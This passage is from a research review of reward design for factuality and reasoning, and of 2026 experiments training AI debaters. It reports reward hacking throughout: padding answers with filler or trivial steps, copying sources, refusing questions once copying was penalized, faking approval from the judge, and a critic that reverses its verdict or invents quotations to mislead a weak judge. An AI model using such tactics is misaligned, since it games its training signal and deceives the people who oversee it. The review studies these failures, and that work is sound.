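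Core works between the splitting and the checking. From all the claims in a text, it selects the set with the greatest total weight, on two conditions. No selected claim may imply another, and a minimum share of them must follow from the sentences they came from. The weight of a claim *c* measures how surprising it is:

*w*(*c*) = min −log P(*c* | *h*), over every *h* in *H*

Here *H* is a list of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "she is a person" or "she is famous", and a language model estimates the probability P. A claim with a 99% probability has a weight of 0.01, while one with a 1% probability has a weight of 4.6. Core discards any claim that the list already implies, and the checker examines only the rest.

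The weights also stop a model from hedging by listing every possibility. If a text says both that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, an ordinary score gives it half credit. Core selects the combined claim that the coin landed both ways, because it is more surprising than the two separate claims together. The combined claim is false, so the text scores zero.

The filter also penalizes honest writers, because it removes some true statements from ordinary text. Under a similar measure, the score for Mistral's ordinary medical answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Someone has to write or generate a list of obvious statements for each subject. A surprising but off-topic fact gets a high weight, so Core needs a separate check for relevance.

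### What training on these scores produced

Jiang and colleagues showed that padding raises the score, but they had taught their models to pad. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) let a model discover how to score well through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The researchers had to deal with two opposite ways of gaming the score. A model can write less, because an answer with one safe, correct fact has the same precision as an answer with fifty. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the most precise of ten sample answers to each question, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of true claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. A model can also write more about an easier topic. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version replied that he was an immigration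 attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The team therefore used a reward with three terms:

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*b*

*T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* the number that are true. The last term, *b*, is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Even the first term slightly favours longer answers, since one true claim scores 1/2 and fifty score 50/51.

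| Reward | Claims that are true | True claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail raised precision, even though a longer answer has more room for errors, because the model added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. A second AI judge preferred the original model's answers nearly two times out of three. This is good evidence that a model will learn to pad without being shown how, though it comes from one small model and no humans checked the answers. The relevance term reduced the padding, but a larger weight on detail brought it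 back.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced this method and four others. They call true but irrelevant statements "filler claims", and found that the reward rises with the number of them in an answer. After training, 36% of the model's biographies contained filler, but their figures do not show that training caused it. Biographies averaged 1.4 filler claims before training and 1.1 after, and answers to general questions averaged 4.0 before and 4.4 after. Models apparently write some filler even without a reward that encourages it. Amatya and colleagues also trained for only a tenth as long as Chen and colleagues, so their model may not have had time to exploit the reward.

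Penalizing one kind of gaming can lead to another. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from a set of passages and rewarded them for the share of their sentences that the passages supported. Qwen3.5-9B learned to copy from the passages. The copied share of its text rose from 39% to 73%, its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and its reward nearly reached the maximum. When the researchers penalized copying, the copied share fell to 12%, but the model declined 65% of the questions, up from 6% before training, and 67% of its sentences added nothing to what was in the question, up from 22%. Penalizing the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour kept the copied share steady, but refusals more than doubled.

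Pham and colleagues then stopped using penalties and instead gave a sentence credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, the passages supported it, and it added something to the question. To test the last condition, they ran the same checker with the question in place of the passages. For a question about a song, "The song was released" would fail because the question alone supports it. Training also compared each sentence with all the others written for the same question, so an empty sentence gained nothing from being in a good answer.

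Across five question sets, empty sentences fell from 28% to 13% and refusals from 5% to 0.2%. Without the test for emptiness, 19% of sentences were empty, and the error rate on one set of expert questions doubled. The drop in refusals has a drawback, because the model also answers questions that the passages can't settle. A debater trained under such a rule might likewise fail to say "I don't know" when it should.

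### Scores that add up reasoning steps

Mathematical reasoning gives a model more direct ways to earn reward by padding. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, usually between 0 and 1. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used such scores to train a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, on mathematics problems. The total reward was the sum of all the step scores plus a reward for a correct final answer.

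The original model solved 24.9% of the test problems. Rewarding only correct answers during training raised this to 30.6%, but adding the step scores to the reward cut it to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems. The model had learned to write many short steps that did nothing. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. It ended with steps of a single word or an emoji, including the step "nothing", which scored 0.13. The whole solution earned more than 146 points from its steps, while a correct final answer earned 5.

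Some invented scores show why adding them up rewards this. The flawed solution below has one bad step, and the padded version adds twenty trivial steps that score 0.95 each:

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Clipped at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Flawed: 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| Flawed, with twenty trivial steps | 21.9 | 0.91 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
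| "Thank you.": 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

When the step scores are added up, the padded solution earns six times as much as the correct one. Gao and colleagues tried two rules to prevent this. Their Clip rule subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so a step loses points if it scores below the threshold and otherwise gets zero. With a threshold of 0.9, the flawed solution gets −0.7 with or without its padding. Their Delta rule gives each step its own score minus the score of the next one. These rewards add up to the first step's score, so the number of steps doesn't affect the total.

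With both rules, accuracy reached 31.4%, slightly above the 30.6% from rewarding correct answers alone. The rules removed the harm, but the step scores added little on this model. Gao and colleagues also tested two familiar remedies on artificial solutions: a fixed penalty for each step and a reward adjusted for length. Both could still favour some kinds of repetition over the correct solution.

### Judging a solution by its worst step

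*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum. Padding can't raise the minimum, so the only way to raise a flawed solution's score is to repair its bad step. In training, every step up to the worst one receives that lowest score, and the steps after it receive nothing.

Their comparison used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5 on five mathematics tests before training. When the researchers added up the scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, and the average later fell to about 30. The model had learned to write steps that planned a solution, because these scored well, and to leave out the riskier steps that carried out the plan. When they used the minimum score instead, the average rose to 49.3.

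Training on the minimum still leaves the model other ways to cheat. After about 270 updates, it began to give empty answers or replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." The process reward model scores each step without information about whether more steps follow, and it does not mark these replies as mistakes. Cheng and colleagues dealt with this by also rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, which raised the average to 53.3. In an earlier version, a faulty adjustment for the number of steps had taught the model to put everything into one very long step.

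More recent experiments have found the same weakness. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained models on competition mathematics using only step scores. The models earned rewards above 0.9 but solved fewer than 4% of the problems. When the reward was the lowest step score, the model avoided mistakes by writing very little and leaving out substance. When it was the last step's score, the model produced elaborate but faulty reasoning.

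Averaging the scores is a possible compromise, and *rePIRL* (2026) uses the average instead of the total as a precaution against gaming. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical questions and found that averaging wasn't enough. The average score rose to its maximum while accuracy fell, because easy steps diluted the bad ones. In the table, twenty trivial steps raise the flawed solution's mean above the correct one's. Fan and colleagues used the minimum score instead and gave no reward to solutions without a readable final answer. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on four sets of medical questions rose from 63.5% to 74.0%.

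Using the minimum step score can penalize long honest solutions. If the scorer wrongly gives one correct step in twenty a low score, a correct solution of twenty steps has a 64% chance of containing at least one such step. A model that learns this will write fewer, larger steps, which are harder to check. The sensitivity limit has much the same effect on arguments that need every part to be true.

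A reward for the form of an answer doesn't always produce padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that earned three points for writing at least three lines of reasoning. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, it averaged about six lines. Correct solutions were longer than incorrect ones and had a larger share of lines with arithmetic in them, the opposite of what empty padding would produce. But this model earned nothing extra for lines after the third, whereas Gao and colleagues' model was rewarded for every step.

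Rewarding useful intermediate work can also lead to stalling. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents rewarded for steps such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on their findings. Late in training, they kept gathering evidence and often stopped without committing to a result. The researchers fixed this by reducing the weight on these steps to zero partway through training. The agents then did about as well as agents trained only on results.

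### Measuring a good decomposition

These experiments suggest four rules for whether the parts a debater offers are well formed. No two parts should have the same meaning, each should be informative, each should be readable on its own, and together they should cover the claim. Core's filter already measures duplication and informativeness, and Pham and colleagues provide another measure of informativeness.

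Researchers who build fact-checking systems have measured the remaining two. *TriQua* (2026) has two large language models judge whether each part follows from the source text and whether a reader can understand the part without that text. *DecMetrics* (2025) joins all the parts and estimates the probability that they imply the original claim.

| Rule | Measure | Gaming it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
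| No duplicates | No part may imply another (Jiang and colleagues) | Rewording a part until the checker misses the overlap |
| Each part informative | Surprise compared with obvious statements (Jiang and colleagues), or failing to follow from the question alone (Pham and colleagues) | Adding surprising facts about something else |
| Each part readable on its own | Judgement by AI models (*TriQua*) | Using a clear sentence with an ambiguous word in it |
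| Parts jointly cover the claim | Probability that the parts together imply it (*DecMetrics*) | Restating the claim as one part, or leaving nearly all the difficulty in one |

The duplicate rule has failed once under training. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the model started writing long, repetitive solutions that still reached the right answer. The researchers gave no reward to solutions in which a program found too much repeated text, and the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program couldn't detect. But a simple rule can sometimes hold. Pham and colleagues looked for sentences with just under the forbidden amount of copying and found slightly fewer after training than before.

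The readability rule would probably not have stopped Alice from shifting her commitment in the prime-counting debate, because her sentences were complete and only the word "between" was ambiguous. The rule catches parts that begin with "it" or "this method", where a debater could later choose what the words refer to.

Following one rule can also make it harder to follow another. In *TriQua*'s comparison, the claims from a system called VeriScore were the easiest to read on their own but followed from the source less often. Making a claim self-contained means adding details, and some of those details may be wrong. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), people rated decompositions from four systems without knowing which system had produced them. One system covered the original text thoroughly by producing overlapping parts, but some of them were trivial,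 such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

A debate protocol could repair some faulty decompositions instead of rejecting them outright. *CREDENCE* (2026) repairs them automatically by removing repetition and splitting parts that contain several claims. Further passes after the first brought no more improvement. Users can choose whether the method should favour small parts or complete coverage when the two conflict. Repair would spare a debater from losing immediately for spelling out an obvious step, but a repair program might change the meaning of a part, and the debater could then disown it.

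Relevance is harder to enforce than any of the four. Amatya and colleagues used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims, and compared its judgements on 300 claims with those of two people. Where the two people agreed, the model was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. If a debater lost whenever such a filter rejected a part, nearly half of those losses would be undeserved.

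A rule that requires full coverage also needs a standard for what a full answer contains. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts, and rewards a model for covering the checklist and for being truthful. The checklist draws on facts that the original model already stated correctly, so it can't show that an answer omits something that model never mentioned.

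### An opponent who can object

A model trained against a fixed checker can keep trying until it finds something the checker misses. In a debate, Bob can respond to the specific padding he sees, even if no one has written a rule for it. For example, he can say that 12 February being a date is irrelevant to the claim, or that two differently worded parts make the same point.

If Bob knows which part is false, recursive debate works much like scoring by the minimum. He directs the debate to the weakest part, and the true parts around it earn Alice nothing. He can also counter the kinds of answers that got around minimum scoring in training. An empty answer gives the judge no reason to believe the claim, and under OpenAI's later rules Bob could dispute whether "Thank you" supports anything. An answer made of one enormous step is harder to counter, because Bob would need a rule that made Alice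 divide it.

This protection is weaker when Bob can't tell which part is false, and if he objects to padding, he may use up a round he needs to look for the false part.

Bob may also pad his objections. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that judge answers and write critiques of them. At first, the researchers rewarded a model for the share of human critics' points that its critiques matched. The model wrote far too many critiques, because each extra one might match another point and carried no penalty. The researchers switched to a score that also penalized unmatched critiques. After longer training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right result fell. The researchers then had the program that compared the critiques check for repetition first.

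These critics were not competing in a debate, but rewarding Bob for every objection the judge accepted would give him the same incentive, unless the rules limited his objections, as OpenAI's rules did in 2019.

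## What trained debaters did: the reinforcement-learning experiments of 2026

Earlier experiments in training debaters gave each debater a side to defend. In 2026, several teams let one model (Alice) choose its own answer and rewarded another (Bob) for criticising it. Nearly all of these debates were flat. Alice wrote a complete solution, Bob criticised it, and a judge ruled on Alice's final answer. Only one experiment was recursive, and its models were too small to split claims coherently. The results are therefore better evidence about evasion and changes of position than about claim-splitting.

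### Agreeing first and condemning last

In July 2026, one team reported training Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics in a format it called propose–critique–decide. The same model played both debaters, Alice and Bob, with different instructions, and a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether Alice's solution was correct. In the short format, Alice gave a solution and Bob critiqued it. The long format added a rebuttal from Alice and a final response from Bob. Bob earned reward whenever the judge rejected the solution, even if it was correct.

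For comparison, the team also trained Alice without a critic, once on the judge's verdicts and once on the known answers. Her accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, both debate formats ended between the two comparison runs, as the team had hoped. With Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the four runs were hard to tell apart, because this judge could recognise nearly all correct solutions from the start.

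Bob learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotive terms, typically as incomplete or short of a full proof. The team calls these spurious critiques. In the long format, he also learned to say in his first critique that the proposal appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in his last speech. After about 50 training steps, Llama's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

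Bob's reversal is the plainest form of commitment shift. He gives opposite verdicts on the same solution, whereas the dishonest debater in the "iceberg" example exploited an ambiguous word. The reversal helps Bob because he speaks last. If he attacked at once, Alice could answer him in her rebuttal. By agreeing first, he gives her nothing to answer, and he then attacks when she has no turns left. The contradiction hurts him only if the judge notices it and cares.

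The team suggests two rule changes. The first would penalize Bob heavily if Alice can identify his critique as spurious. This penalty depends on the judge that Bob has already learned to fool, and it gives Alice a reason to call every critique spurious. The second would have both sides make their final statements simultaneously. Bob could then no longer tailor his last speech to Alice's rebuttal, but he could still reverse himself, because she would write her final statement while he still appeared to agree with her.

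A commitment rule would deal with the reversal more directly. If Bob lost whenever his last verdict contradicted his first, the judge would only have to compare two statements. But an honest Bob who found a real error on a second reading would have to keep quiet about it. A milder rule could let him change his mind but give Alice another turn to reply. Cross-examination is another option, but the team did not test it. The team doesn't know whether such repairs would make the protocol robust or only lead to subtler failures.

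In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) required the critic to decide whether it agreed with the solution before making any speeches, and did not let it switch sides afterwards. Both debaters then spoke at the same time in each round. The commitment rule made an open reversal impossible, but the experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show how a debater trained to win would try to get around the rule.

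### Learning from bad verdicts

Alice kept improving even though the judge got worse, because training compared eight of her solutions to the same question, so only the differences between their scores mattered. Suppose Bob's attacks leave the judge accepting 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge then rejects most correct solutions, but they still score four times as much on average as wrong ones, so Alice learns to write more of them.

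This helps only people who want a better Alice. Anyone who used the judge's verdict to decide whether a particular solution was right would do much worse after training.

The results come from a single random seed. The team spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the run without a critic, and it did not try an untrained critic. The debaters' instructions also included a note about seeking the truth, and the team did not measure its effect. Each 100-step run cost about $250. The team describes its results as signs of life, not as a comparison of methods.

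### A critic with one short speech

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reported a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. The debaters, Alice and Bob, were copies of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes.

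When Alice trained without a critic, her accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while her reward kept rising. With Bob as the critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is small, but the lack of a decline matters more, because on a task without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

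Without a critic, Alice learned to write approving remarks from Bob or the judge into her own solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such impersonations. In one problem, she had to count the possible orders in which a secretary might type the remaining letters from a pile. She assumed that the last letter always came first and got 128 instead of the correct 704. She then wrote that Bob could find no flaws and that the judge would follow her easily, and the judge accepted her answer. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

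Alice didn't show these habits when Bob was there to criticise her, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. Both debaters thus made the same excuse as those in the 2019 physics debates, that the question was poorly specified. Bob's quibbles occasionally won him some of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

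Bob's default instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that changed the answer. He often confirmed correct solutions early in training, but rarely did by the end. A different prompt, which told him to make the strongest case against Alice, led to the same behaviour, so his reward influenced him more than his instructions did.

Bob could also be vague. In one debate, he asked the judge to look carefully at how Alice had calculated a derivative but did not say what was wrong with it. Alice couldn't refute an unnamed error, so she explained why the calculation was standard, and the judge correctly sided with her. Bob may not have learned this from training, because one of the team's prompts told him to direct the judge's attention to part of the solution when he couldn't find a mistake.

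### Keeping the critic short

In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob exploited the judge's tendency to favour longer arguments. His critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a summary with the same title as the paper, say that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse. OpenAI had similarly capped objections at 250 characters in 2019. Such limits make it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle error. In the runs with a 150-word limit, Bob also became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language.

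The team then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Bob responded by inventing quotations from Alice's solutions and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was allowed to write a rebuttal, her accuracy returned almost to its level with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. Her rebuttals were not especially good arguments, since she too used capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. With the stronger judge, a rebuttal made no difference.

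Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so his critiques only need to push her towards correct solutions. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of guilt. But they admit that he fell short of this ideal, and list his judge hacking among the main problems to solve.

The argument is less convincing for recursive debate, in which Bob also has to lead the judge to the false part. If he has learned to bluff instead of finding errors, he may choose a branch where Alice is right. A side experiment suggests that finding an error is easier for him than getting the judge to see it. Kenton and colleagues found that Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.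 They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to provide a clear signal or too hard to change.

In another side experiment, the researchers had Alice work without a critic and split her solution into numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check one step at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and later fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. They did not analyse these solutions in detail, so nobody knows whether she also learned to pad them with trivial steps.

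Some of the delay in reward hacking may have come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so she would probably have taken longer to learn to cheat even with a useless critic. In separate preliminary runs, the team allowed draws or used a critic that did not learn, but neither version did better than training without a critic.

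### Choosing the best of many speeches

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested the effect of extra rounds without training the models. Its July 2026 study used best-of-*N* selection, generating many answers and keeping the one the judge scored highest. This imitates training because both select for what the judge scores highly. The team generated 50 solutions to each question with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and estimated how likely the solution was to be correct.

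The team also optimised Bob by selecting the critiques that lowered the judge's estimate most, which let it vary the pressure on each debater separately. The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean. The team chose ones that Sonnet sometimes solved but usually got wrong.

On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critique reversed this, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on the visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs. When Alice was instead given as much extra thinking as the debate used, she did worse than with debate on programming and puzzles but better on the proofs.

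Making Bob more persuasive, by contrast, hardly changed Alice's accuracy. A follow-up analysis posted under the study found that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while using only the most damaging one helped very little. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who concluded from their preliminary runs that Bob has to train alongside Alice. The two results are hard to compare because best-of-*N* selection can't teach Alice a trick that works across many questions, which is how she cheated in the DeepMind runs. It may therefore understate the need for a critic who adapts.

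One of the study's examples shows what a persuasive critique looked like. Alice's program used a formula, guessed from a single test case, for the expected number of random steps needed to visit every point on a branching tree. In one critique, Bob worked through several small cases, concluded each time that the formula matched, and insisted that it was wrong anyway. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In another, he considered a tree with two branches of one step each and said that the formula gives 6 when the correct value is 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct value is 5, so Bob was right that the formula was wrong, but he persuaded the judge with an incorrect value.

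In the other example, even Bob's best critique did not identify an input on which the program failed. He listed three flaws, but the second and third depended on the first, which he had not shown. Here the critic turned one unproven claim into three, which is the closest these flat debates came to subclaim proliferation. He didn't learn this from any reward, since his instructions asked for one to three flaws.

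### When the judge stops checking

Elasky and colleagues tested when a critique helps a weak judge assess an answer. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a model argues for its solution unopposed. On programming and logic problems, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two. The gains came mostly from the judge rejecting wrong solutions.

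The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B was the judge, it often didn't check them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one, where it mostly summarised what the critic had said. This would make spurious critiques much more effective, because a judge that doesn't check a claim can't reward the critic for being honest about it.

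In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post updated in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added three mathematics pairings. Debate then beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings. One of the five is a doubtful success, because the judge, gpt-oss-20B, scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Alice's unopposed arguments had misled the judge, and adding Bob only brought its score back to about what it was without any arguments.

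Elasky and colleagues also compared the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, when Bob was right and when he was wrong. For the larger Qwen models, it fell from 0.875 to 0.466. They conclude that the judge was probably approving Bob's opinion without checking it much of the time, despite instructions to verify solutions itself.

Rebuttals added almost nothing in these debates. For the pairs that benefited in the original five, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. This may not hold in training, where the debaters can learn to use the extra speeches, as Bob did when he began to reverse himself. One reader objected that a critic who is free to agree acts more like the judge's assistant than an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format is collaborative and hope to train models in adversarial debate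 as well.

### What the flat formats allowed

Only one of these formats gave the critic a chance to reverse his verdict, and there he learned to do it:

| Experiment | Order of speeches | Could Bob reverse his verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, short format | Solution, critique | No, he speaks once |
| Qwen3-30B, long format | Solution, critique, rebuttal, final response | Yes, and he learned to |
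| Kenton and colleagues | Solution, critique, sometimes a rebuttal | No, he speaks once |
| Arcadia Alignment | Solution, critique, sometimes a rebuttal | No, he speaks once |
| Elasky and colleagues | Solution and stance, then simultaneous speeches | No, the rules fix his side |

Arcadia Alignment's prompts forbade both debaters to concede, as did the prompts Carro and colleagues gave their AI debaters. A refusal to admit an error in these debates therefore can't count as an evasion the models discovered for themselves. The ban also means neither experiment can test a rule like OpenAI's, which required debaters to concede or challenge each objection.

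Debaters found another way to avoid each other's arguments when both proposed an answer. Elasky and colleagues gave up on this format because the judge scored debaters only on their answers, which gave them no reason to engage with each other. The team that trained Qwen3-30B had similar trouble because its debaters often proposed essentially the same solution, then agreed or argued about superficial details. Having one debater criticise the other's proposal makes them disagree, but it also gives the critic a reason to object to everything.

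### The recursive experiment

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models in prover–estimator debate on multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, whose passages are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Alice (the prover) split the claim into parts, Bob (the estimator) estimated how likely each part was to be true, and Alice picked a part to split further. A larger model, either GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, then judged the leaf claim by majority vote over several attempts.

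Alice and Bob both started as Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Guan and Hou say that the agents settled on degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or carried no information, but their measurements show less deliberate behaviour. Alice behaved almost exactly as she had before training, and her average reward was mostly negative. Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no upward trend. Training lasted at most 100 rounds and updated Alice only every fifth round, so she received at most 20 updates.

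When the experiment was repeated with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, Alice's average reward stayed near zero and the accuracy of Bob's estimates kept fluctuating. In a sample debate from the 3B model, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the leaf claim had no direct connection to the first subclaim, so a verdict on the leaf provided no evidence about the answer. Bob gave estimates close to 0.5 at every level, although he could read the passage.

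Nothing in the results suggests that these models had learned to stall or refuse to commit on purpose, although this looks like stalling by Alice and refusal to commit by Bob. Alice had barely changed from her starting model, and Bob may not have had the answers. A dishonest debater could produce the same transcript deliberately.

The changed reward gave Bob little reason to take risks. In the theory, he loses whatever Alice gains by finding a mistake in his estimates. Guan and Hou instead trained him to minimise the Brier score, the squared difference between his estimate and the correct value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. An estimate of 0.5 always scores 0.25, while a confident mistake can score almost 1, so hedging is sensible if he can't tell true claims from false ones. Under the original rules, an Alice who knew that a part was true could gain half a point, before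 scaling, by saying that an estimate of 0.5 was too low, but the Alice in these experiments probably didn't know.

In another respect, the change made Bob's task easier. He learned from the larger model's labels for the subclaims, whereas in the theory people judge only the claim at the end of each debate. He still did not improve even with this help, which suggests that the main trouble was the models' difficulty in reading long passages and writing coherent subclaims, rather than the change in incentives.

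The experiment has little bearing on the theorem about honest debaters, because the theorem assumes that Alice knows the answers to the parts of her claim and can offer a stable decomposition. Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the framework. They call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale, but they also list the small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the training with a model that can already split claims sensibly.

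The experiment couldn't test obfuscated arguments either, because the trees were shallow, none had a deliberately hidden flaw, and the researchers did not measure whether Alice was hiding anything. As a baseline, they describe a version of ordinary recursive debate in which a challenger picks the branch, but they report no results for it.

Guan and Hou propose to fix the decompositions before training again. They would check how well each subclaim follows from its parent, discard those that follow poorly, and train Bob on the rest until his estimates improve. They would also try limiting Alice to a few kinds of subclaim, such as a quotation from the passage or a statement that one claim implies another. A program could largely enforce this well-formedness rule, but the rule would exclude honest arguments that don't fit the permitted kinds. They would test deep trees with hidden flaws only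 after these steps.

Arcadia Alignment also plans to study protocols that reward debaters for splitting problems into simpler claims. Its present method quickly becomes expensive as debates get deeper. Three speeches took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question, and a fourth with 20 versions of each reply would take about a million more calls.
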